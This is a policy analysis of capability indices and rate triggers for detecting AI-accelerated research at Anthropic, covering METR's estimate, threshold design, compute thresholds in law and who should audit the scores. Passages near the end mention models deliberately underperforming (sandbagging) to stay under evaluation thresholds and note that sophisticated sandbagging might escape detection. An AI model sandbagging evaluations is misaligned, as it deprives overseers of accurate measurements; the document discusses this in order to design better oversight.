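Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

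Leading indicators are signs of faster research that appear before better models do. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of these indicators, not the AECI slope, implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still thought it probably hadn't been. No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2, so the verdict rested on judgement.

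### November: METR's estimate and Anthropic's filing

METR published its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On the AECI alone, the slope ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

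With an interval that wide, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeded two. A developer that had promised to act once that chance reached 25% would have acted, but one that had promised to act once its best estimate reached two would not have.

The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the choice of method. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate Anthropic's later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

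A change of less than two points a year in the baseline alone can move the ratio across the threshold. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend in METR's chart as 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15. Anthropic's April figure for the earlier trend was 13.6, which would make the ratio 2.1. The two baseline figures may not be strictly comparable, since Anthropic can refit the index between reports.

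Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so its next statements appeared in a prospectus, whose versions Zinner compares. In the first version, on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, concluded that the model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a further amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the two documents don't contradict each other, because the card is about a single model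 and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic therefore used a forecast to decide that it had crossed its threshold. A simple commitment to act when the AECI slope ratio reached two could have required action in April or still not have required it in November, depending on the choice of breakpoint and baseline.

### One jump or a faster pace

Sceptics can accept every score and still deny that the pace of progress has changed. On this view, Mythos Preview was a step up to a larger kind of model, and progress kept its usual pace before and after it.

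The arithmetic in the table above is evidence against a single jump as the full explanation. A jump of 5.8 points would give a ratio of about 1.4 a year after the breakpoint, but METR measured 1.9 over roughly that period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a single jump could explain the results for public models alone, but not once Anthropic's internal models are included. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

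The internal models add less evidence than the same number of independent models would. In METR's chart, two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay thinks each pair is two checkpoints (saved versions) of the same underlying model. If that is right, each pair is closer to one observation than to two.

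dprkay also redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one, and this fitted the data well. That would be a real acceleration, but short of a doubling. A developer could allow for it by fitting the jump and the slope separately. With so few models after the break, though, the fit would struggle to divide the rise between the two.

### A new training method that arrived late

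A different objection accepts that the pace increased but attributes this to reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* uses the public ECI, on which the industry's frontier began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models were introduced. This was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024, but they showed one of similar size in late 2025 that is visible in the public index alone.

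Each company thus sped up once, by a factor of about two, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024 to cause it. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reasoning training shouldn't explain both speedups, with Anthropic adopting it about a year after OpenAI.

This challenge is serious because the policy compares current progress with a baseline, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help. If reasoning training alone doubles a developer's pace, the baseline already includes that doubling, and the AECI shows little acceleration beyond it.

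METR partly accepts the objection, since it believes that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On this account, a new method started the faster pace and AI assistance has kept it going. Anthropic took a similar view in its August report. The dates are also a problem for the objection, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The objection holds only if the large-scale version of the training came well after that release.

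Future scores should help settle this. A single change of method would produce a steeper but straight line after the break, whereas a feedback loop would produce one that keeps bending upwards. nostalgebraist describes both companies' trends after their breaks as roughly linear, but a gentle bend would be hard to see in a year of noisy scores.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If METR's 80% refers to the extra progress, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 by which the slope ratio exceeds one, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls its figure substantially uncertain, and much of the evidence behind it is secret. But the size of the speed-up offers another way to check how much of it is due to AI.

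Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that researchers discover. In the policy's example, the two contribute equally. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because one part compute plus three parts software makes four parts, up from two.

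Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, with each input raised to a power:

speed of software progress = L^0.5 × K^0.5

L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, both relative to their old levels. With K fixed at 1, a threefold speed-up requires L = 9, so AI would have to let each researcher do nine days' work in one day. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models.

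In April, Anthropic itself estimated that a doubling would need a far larger uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the uplift of about four it had observed. Cotra's formula gives the same answer if the exponent on labour is about 0.3 instead of 0.5. With the reported uplift of 12, overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast as the baseline if the exponent is 0.5, and about 1.6 times as fast if it is 0.3. The same staff reports can therefore put Anthropic above or below its threshold, depending on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

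The reports may also be wrong. Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, a two- or threefold uplift is well below what either Cotra or Anthropic thinks a doubling requires.

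### Waiting for the trend to show

Any growth rate is calculated from existing models, which reflect research done months earlier. Suppose a developer compares its growth on the index over the past twelve months with its old trend, and its true pace suddenly doubles. The measured ratio is 1.25 after three months and 1.5 after six. It reaches 2 only after a full year, when the developer has made two years' progress at the old pace.

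Measuring growth over a shorter window detects acceleration sooner but is much noisier. If each model's index has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.8. Over a year, in which the old trend would add 13.6 points, an error of that size shifts the ratio of measured growth to the old trend by about 0.2. Over two months, it shifts the ratio by more than 1.2, so a developer whose progress hasn't accelerated could easily measure a doubling.

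This lag weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for the method. In April, the company described the slope ratio as a good way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, since there can be none if progress isn't accelerating at all. That holds for the period the slope covers, but an unchanged slope in October doesn't rule out a speed-up that began in August. AI could also be contributing a great deal while the overall rate of progress stays the same, if ideas are getting harder to find and AI is only offsetting that difficulty.

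The policy's use of "expect" is a sensible response to the lag, because it lets Anthropic act on leading indicators. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they could check a slope. The November filing doesn't identify the future models behind the determination or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR's list of material it could not publish includes forecasts for future models.

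Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence about the past that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can see the AECI curve and METR's conclusions, but not most of the evidence connecting them. Cotra, who has not seen the unredacted version either, reads the public report as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

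### A false alarm and a steady line

The frontier's rate of growth on the public ECI roughly doubled in 2024, so a trigger set at twice the previous rate could have fired. That would have been a false alarm for a rule meant to detect feedback loops, in which AI speeds up AI research, because AI systems were not yet doing much of that research and the most likely cause was reasoning training. A developer might still want to review its safeguards when the pace of progress doubles for any reason, since it has half as long to prepare.

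How one describes that episode depends on the curve one fits. Epoch AI's study of whether capabilities have accelerated compares seven curves, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one break, and smooth curves that keep getting steeper. For the line with a break, software determines whether the data justify the break, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. This is better than choosing the breakpoint after seeing which model stands out, because an analyst looking for a striking break will usually find one.

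The version with separate lines for reasoning models points to another problem, which is that the frontier can accelerate when a faster-improving developer takes the lead, even if no developer speeds up. If one developer gains 10 points a year and another starts behind but gains 20, the frontier rises by 10 points a year until the second overtakes the first and by 20 afterwards, a slope ratio of two. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. A rate trigger based on the whole industry would need to check whether any single developer's trend had changed.

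Google DeepMind has its own capability index, which gave the opposite result to Anthropic's. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its progress. The index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

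Google DeepMind may really have accelerated less, since companies differ in how much of their research they hand to AI. But its reasoning about Argon resembles Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos Preview in April, when the model beat the trend and Anthropic credited something other than AI. Seven months later, Anthropic declared its threshold met. The News International reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was also calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Because each company computes its own index from its own benchmarks, comparing the two slopes isn't enough to determine how much their rates of progress differ.

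### When only the order is reliable

All these estimates depend on the distances between scores, whereas a level trigger depends only on their order. Suppose someone replaces every index value C with g(C), where g is any function that always rises as C rises. Model scores and the trigger level L both change, but the order doesn't:

C ≥ L exactly when g(C) ≥ g(L)

If an increasing function g rescales both the index and the threshold, the same models cross the threshold. The ratio of the index's later growth rate to its earlier one stays the same only if g shifts the whole scale or stretches it evenly. Any other g multiplies this ratio by roughly g′(late)/g′(early), where g′ measures how much g stretches the scale around the late or early models.

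The scores of the invented models below rise by 15 points in one year and 29 in the next, close to METR's figures for Anthropic. The second and third rows show the same models on two other scales that rank them in the same order.

| Scale | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 | Oct 2026 | Slope ratio | Level trigger | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original index, C | 130 | 145 | 174 | 1.93 | 160 | Oct 2026 only |
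| 100 × ln(C) | 486.8 | 497.7 | 515.9 | 1.67 | 507.5 | Oct 2026 only |
| C²/100 | 169.0 | 210.3 | 302.8 | 2.24 | 256.0 | Oct 2026 only |

The level trigger fires at the same model on all three scales, but a rate trigger set at two fires only on the third. Every model's benchmark scores could be the same on all three scales, because an analyst can change the assumed curve relating capability to score to match the scale.

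Time horizons have the same problem. Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a developer whose models could handle steadily harder tasks would move quickly through that range. Its time horizon would appear to accelerate and then slow down, even though the underlying pace of progress hadn't changed.

The AECI's scale is least certain at the top, and the late slope depends on that part. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few hard ones determined how far the model scored above other models. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks, it stretches the top of the scale and inflates the slope ratio.

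Anthropic's definition of doubling partly avoids this because it measures progress in years of the baseline trend instead of index points. If a new model reaches a level that the old trend took two years to reach, the number of points gained doesn't matter. But the newest models score higher than any from the baseline period, so Anthropic has to extend the old trend line to estimate when it would have reached them. That estimate depends on the index's scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another.

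Comparing developers could remove that step. Suppose one developer goes from the level of GPT-5 to the level of Mythos Preview in a year, and another, whose research AI has not sped up, takes two years to make the same progress. The first developer moved twice as fast between those levels on any scale that ranks the models correctly. But the comparison has to wait until the slower developer finishes, by which time the faster one could be another two years' progress ahead.

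## What a crossing should set off and who should compute the number

A developer can't wait two years to find out how fast its research was moving, so it has to commit in advance to acting on an imperfect number. How much error it can tolerate depends on the action it commits to.

An index could be used in three ways. As the sole trigger, it would require safeguards above a threshold and not below it. As a tripwire, it would only require the developer to run full hazard-specific evaluations, whose results would determine the safeguards. As a backstop, it would supplement evaluations that the developer runs anyway, and safeguards would apply by default above a high threshold unless the developer could show that they weren't needed.

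| Job | A false alarm costs | A miss costs | Objections that remain serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trigger | Months of restrictions on a harmless model | A dangerous model has no safeguards | Nearly all: uneven abilities, benchmark weights, revisions, the loose link to any hazard |
| Tripwire | A round of specialist testing | Nobody runs the tests that would have found the danger | Specialised models, deliberately low scores |
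| Backstop | The work of proving safety, or needless safeguards if the proof fails | The developer depends on its ordinary evaluations, as it does now | Errors that affect the index and the evaluations alike |

Measurement error does little harm when the index is used as a tripwire for testing. If a different set of benchmarks shifts a model's score by three points, the developer tests a few months too early or too late. Acting is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss. Suppose a miss causes a loss of 100 units, a needless round of testing 1 and needless safeguards 20. The developer should then test at a probability of about 1% but impose safeguards only at about 17%. With the invented hazard levels used earlier (mean 150, standard deviation 4), those probabilities put the tripwire at 140.7 and the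 safeguards at 146.1.

But a tripwire can make a developer less safe. Suppose the index misses 10% of dangerous models and the hazard-specific evaluations also miss 10%, independently. A developer that evaluates every model misses 10% of the dangerous ones, while one that evaluates only the models above the index threshold misses 19%, because a dangerous model can be missed at either step. Lowering the threshold until the index misses only 1% reduces the total to about 11%. A tripwire therefore makes sense where the alternative is no thorough testing, as with small developers, intermediate versions of a model and models for internal use, but it is a poor reason to stop evaluating a flagship model.

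With a backstop, a dangerous model goes without safeguards only if both methods miss it, which in this example happens 1% of the time. But the backstop adds nothing if the developer can lift the safeguards by citing the same evaluations that missed the danger. The 1% figure also assumes that the two methods' errors are independent, which may not be true, since a weak harness or a model that underperforms on purpose would lower both sets of results.

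Rate triggers are best suited to use as tripwires for further investigation, because a faster pace doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes ECI trends as very useful for detecting acceleration, but adds that an acceleration would be easier to interpret if the index translated directly into real-world impact. A crossing could require the developer to let in outside investigators. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and at its recent pace the AECI would have risen about six points in that time. A developer worried about the pace doubling would therefore have to call in investigators earlier, perhaps at a slope ratio of 1.5.

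### General thresholds already in use

The closest existing model for an index tripwire is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. Such a developer runs only cheap tests as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below set limits on every one of a list of general benchmarks. METR's examples are question-answering, maths and programming tests, with limits below the best scores of early 2024.
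- It also scores below limits on cheap tests related to hazards, such as questions about laboratory protocols. METR wants these limits well below expert level. On one of its suggested tests, BioLP-Bench, the average expert scores 38.4% and OpenAI's o1 scores 33%.
- The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must run intensive evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and adopt whatever safeguards the results show are needed. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluations that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

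For this condition, METR's template uses a list of benchmark limits rather than an index. Under the list, excellent programming scores set off the trigger however bad the model is at maths, whereas an index could miss a specialist model because its average is low. But each benchmark added to the list is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of exceeding each limit by luck, it will exceed at least one of four limits 19% of the time and at least one of ten 40% of the time. An index averages out that luck, along with some of the real differences between skills. The template's other two conditions would be just as necessary with an index, because they cover models that general benchmarks miss.

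Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, used a relative trigger instead of a fixed level. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing. A model trained with twice the operations of its predecessor, using a method twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. METR's template has the same fourfold rule, measured from the last fully evaluated model, with a maximum of six months between evaluations.

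A rule like this limits how far a developer can go beyond the last model it examined properly, so nobody has to know at what level a hazard begins. An index could set the same kind of limit. In the example in Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. At its old pace, the AECI would rise between eight and nine points in that time, roughly the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Unlike a fixed calendar schedule, a promise to re-evaluate after every eight points would make testing more frequent as progress sped up. It would have meant testing about every seven months at the old pace and every three to four months at the recent one.

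Effective compute was a reasonable measure when nearly all progress came from pretraining. But developers estimated it largely from how well models predicted text, so, like pretraining loss, it misses gains from reinforcement learning that an index picks up.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The threshold is a legal backstop, but crossing it triggers duties to assess and reduce risk, not a particular safeguard. The Commission can also revise the threshold and use benchmarks to designate models below it, so it could use an index.

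California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most of the law's requirements apply only to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

As methods improve, developers can build more capable models without crossing either compute threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53 will miss powerful models trained with less compute, since algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after about four and a half years, a developer could match a model trained at California's threshold with a tenth of the compute, which is the EU's threshold. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, it would take just over two years.

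An early draft of California's SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed this by also covering models expected to be about as capable as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. *SB 1047 is weakened* records that an amendment replaced that clause with a compute threshold and a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. One way to apply the original clause would have been to score the reference model on a capability index and cover every model that scored higher. The replacement was easier to check but lost the link to capability.

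| Trigger | Precision | Lead time | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Exact count, but a loose and drifting link to capability | Known before training starts | Auditors can use computing records |
| Effective compute | Allows for better methods, but can miss gains made after pretraining | Forecast before training and updated during it | Outsiders need the developer's private experiments |
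| Capability index | Uncertain by several points, but much closer to what the model can do | Forecast from the trend, then measured once the model can take the tests | Outsiders can rerun the tests if they have access to the model |

Compute and an index have largely complementary strengths. A developer could schedule tests before training begins, based on planned compute, and then, at each scheduled point, use the index to decide whether fuller evaluations are due.

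### Writing the commitment

A tripwire based on an index might read like this:

> The developer will score every model it trains, released or not, on the January 2027 edition of the index. If there is at least a 5% chance that a model is above 155, the developer will finish its cyber and biological evaluations before releasing the model or using it for research. If it has not finished them within 60 days, it will apply the safeguards as if the model had failed.

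The deadline in the last sentence matters because without it, a developer that promised to evaluate could keep postponing the verdict. Most of the other details address ways the obligation could change without anyone deciding to change it.

Because Epoch AI's periodic updates can move old scores, the commitment should name a frozen edition of the index, with a fixed list of benchmarks and a fixed difficulty and slope for each. Strong models would saturate that list within a year or two, so the developer would need a new edition about once a year. It could convert the threshold by using a named model that scored exactly at the threshold in the old edition. If the old threshold was 155 and that model scores 157 in the new edition, the new threshold is 157.

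Someone also has to choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These are good criteria for charting progress, but wide use makes test questions more likely to leak, and economic value has little to do with danger. An index that triggers safeguards would need more private tests and more tests of skills relevant to the hazards those safeguards address.

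Acting once there is a 5% probability that the true score is above the line is the same as acting when the upper end of a 90% interval crosses it. If the line is at 155, the developer would act at a best estimate of about 151.7 with a standard error of 2 points, and at about 146.8 with a standard error of 5. A developer that wants to avoid a false alarm therefore has a reason to run more benchmarks, since a narrower interval raises the estimate at which it has to act. If the lower end counted instead, the developer could delay acting by testing as little as possible.

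A commitment that began at release would miss the unreleased models most likely to speed up AI research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic recently adopted a rule for such models. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to the report. At its recent pace, the AECI rises about one point in 14 days and about seven in 90.

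A waiting period is a good example of a definite action, because anyone with access to the records can count the days. The wait can start without an index, but it requires a rule for what counts as a new frontier model. Otherwise, a developer could describe a much stronger model as an update to an old one. A reasonable test would be a rise of three index points over the last model that completed the wait, provided that small increases across successive updates count toward the total.

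Under METR's template, developers try several harnesses, train models to use tools, and read transcripts for simple failures. The commitment should also specify the budget for each task and require testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It seems sensible to retest existing models at least every six months, which is METR's maximum interval.

New evidence about a hazard may show that the threshold is in the wrong place. Under the template, a committee must approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer must publish the change and keep a log of earlier versions. Two weeks seems too short for an index, because a developer will often know roughly how its next model will score much further ahead than that, and could raise the threshold in time to keep the model below it. A safer rule would let the developer lower the threshold immediately but raise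 it only with an outside reviewer's agreement, and only for models whose training starts after the announcement.

SB 53 allows slower recalibration. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a state agency must recommend changes to the law's key definitions every year. ARI, an advocacy group, doubts this would work federally, where amending a law can take years even if everyone agrees on the need. An index threshold written into a federal statute could easily remain in force after its benchmarks become obsolete, so legislators would do better to let an agency set it.

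If a revision to the index, such as the switch to Bayesian estimation that Barry announced, moves a model above the line, the developer could treat that as a new crossing, with the same 60 days to finish its evaluations. If a revision moves a model below the line, any safeguards should stay until hazard-specific evidence supports removing them.

This asymmetry protects against convenient revisions, but it also adds false alarms. Suppose a model's score averages two points below the line, and each revision independently moves it around that average with a standard deviation of one point. The score has a 2% chance of being above the line after any one revision, but a 24% chance of being above it at least once in twelve revisions. Yearly revisions would produce far fewer false alarms than monthly ones.

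### Who should compute it

Once the scores exist, anyone with the code can compute the index quickly. Ensuring that the scores are honest and complete is harder.

The developer is in the best position to compute the index. It can test a model during training, test a version that doesn't refuse requests, and search its training data for leaked benchmark questions. But it also has the strongest interest in the result. An index built mostly from internal benchmarks, like Anthropic's, makes this conflict of interest worse, because outsiders can't rerun the tests or see which ones the company left out.

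Outside evaluators have less reason to bias the result, but they depend on the developer for access. Epoch AI can score only what it can test or what others have published. METR had much more access at Anthropic, but Anthropic could redact what METR published. Their agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, a term worth copying. For an index, the developer could keep the benchmark questions and model details secret but let the evaluator publish the score, its interval and whether it crossed the threshold.

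Anthropic has endorsed part of this arrangement. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports, and that governments and industry set standards for those evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits among five principles for legislation.

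A public body could compel access and treat all developers alike. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued for this early on, proposing that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems because they lacked the timely, detailed information needed to govern them. A public body could also help with the competitor problem in a way no company can, by telling each developer whether any rival had crossed the threshold without revealing whose model it was or its score.

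*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring developers to spend minimum shares of their compute on certain uses, for example 70% on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish. The government would measure capabilities with a unified metric such as the ECI, preferably including private benchmarks, and adjust the minimums according to the results. Third parties could test unreleased models. Because the minimums would adjust with the index, an error of two points would change a percentage slightly instead of switching an obligation on or off.

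Some official evaluators already have the statistical skills. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They measured safe behaviour rather than capability, and found that three factors explained most of the differences: strictness in refusing, truthfulness and harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, they could estimate a model's score from about ten questions, chosen based on its earlier answers, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

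If that carried over to capability tests, an official evaluator could check a developer's reported scores by asking a few well-chosen questions. Long agentic tasks would be harder to check this way, since even ten of them can take a great deal of compute. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also detected naive sandbagging (simple attempts to score low on purpose) and cases in which a provider had swapped the model behind its service. Both checks would be useful near a threshold, although a more sophisticated attempt might escape them.

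It may be most practical to divide the work. The developer would run most of the tests and hand over the full results, an outside evaluator would rerun a sample and add private tests, and a public body would choose the edition of the index and set the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) finds a similar approach in SB 53, under which companies design and disclose their practices and government bodies check their claims. California may soon go further. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the governor's November proposal includes mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI. A cap would require some measure of self-improvement, and an index's growth rate is one candidate.

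When Anthropic first proposed a set of public measures, it did not include a capability index. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company published three measures on September 17: how much AI research and development AI does itself, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives a snapshot of each from inside the company and promises that embedded evaluators from several organisations will monitor them. Kaplan did not add overall capability to the quantities worth tracking until December.

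An advantage of the September measures over an index is that they describe the process producing the next model. A rise in the share of research done by AI could show up months before any change in the slope of capability scores. But that share doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research, and outsiders would find it hard to check without access to the company's systems. Compute is easier to check, and Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

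### The case for direct thresholds

A developer concerned about biological weapons could drop the index and set its threshold on how much a model helps with them. Most safety frameworks already do this, and legislators have moved in the same direction. In 2025, a California Assembly committee amended SB 53, then a bill, to require developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response.

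Lifland and colleagues see a use for the ECI but would eventually regulate risk itself, with independent assessors enforcing a limit such as less than 1% existential risk per month. They call their simpler rules imperfect proxies for that goal. Unlike an index threshold, which treats models with the same score alike regardless of their safety, a risk limit would reward developers for choosing safer but less efficient designs. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective and therefore more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

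Defenders of an index can accept direct thresholds as the basis for safeguards and still want to use a general score to decide when to test. Trials with novices and specialists are too slow to run on every version of every model. A general score can also catch hazards that a threshold table omits, such as the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview.

The backstop is harder to defend against this objection because a direct threshold can also require safeguards by default. Under METR's template, a developer applies the safeguards unless it can find reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, which puts the burden of proof on the developer without any index. To find that evidence, the developer looks for a task that anyone causing the harm would need to be able to do, and shows that the model still fails it after fine-tuning and serious effort with tools.

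An index would still help outsiders judge that proof. Suppose a developer reports that a new model can't do a cyber task that an earlier model of its own did reliably, even though the earlier model scored ten points lower on the index. The new model may be weaker at hacking, or the developer may have tested it badly. Without a common scale, an outside reviewer might not notice that the result needed explaining. The template also allows a developer to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it is generally weaker than one that has already passed full evaluation. That argument is much riskier, since a model can be weaker overall but stronger in the dangerous capability, and a developer should have to support it with at least a few quick tests for that capability.
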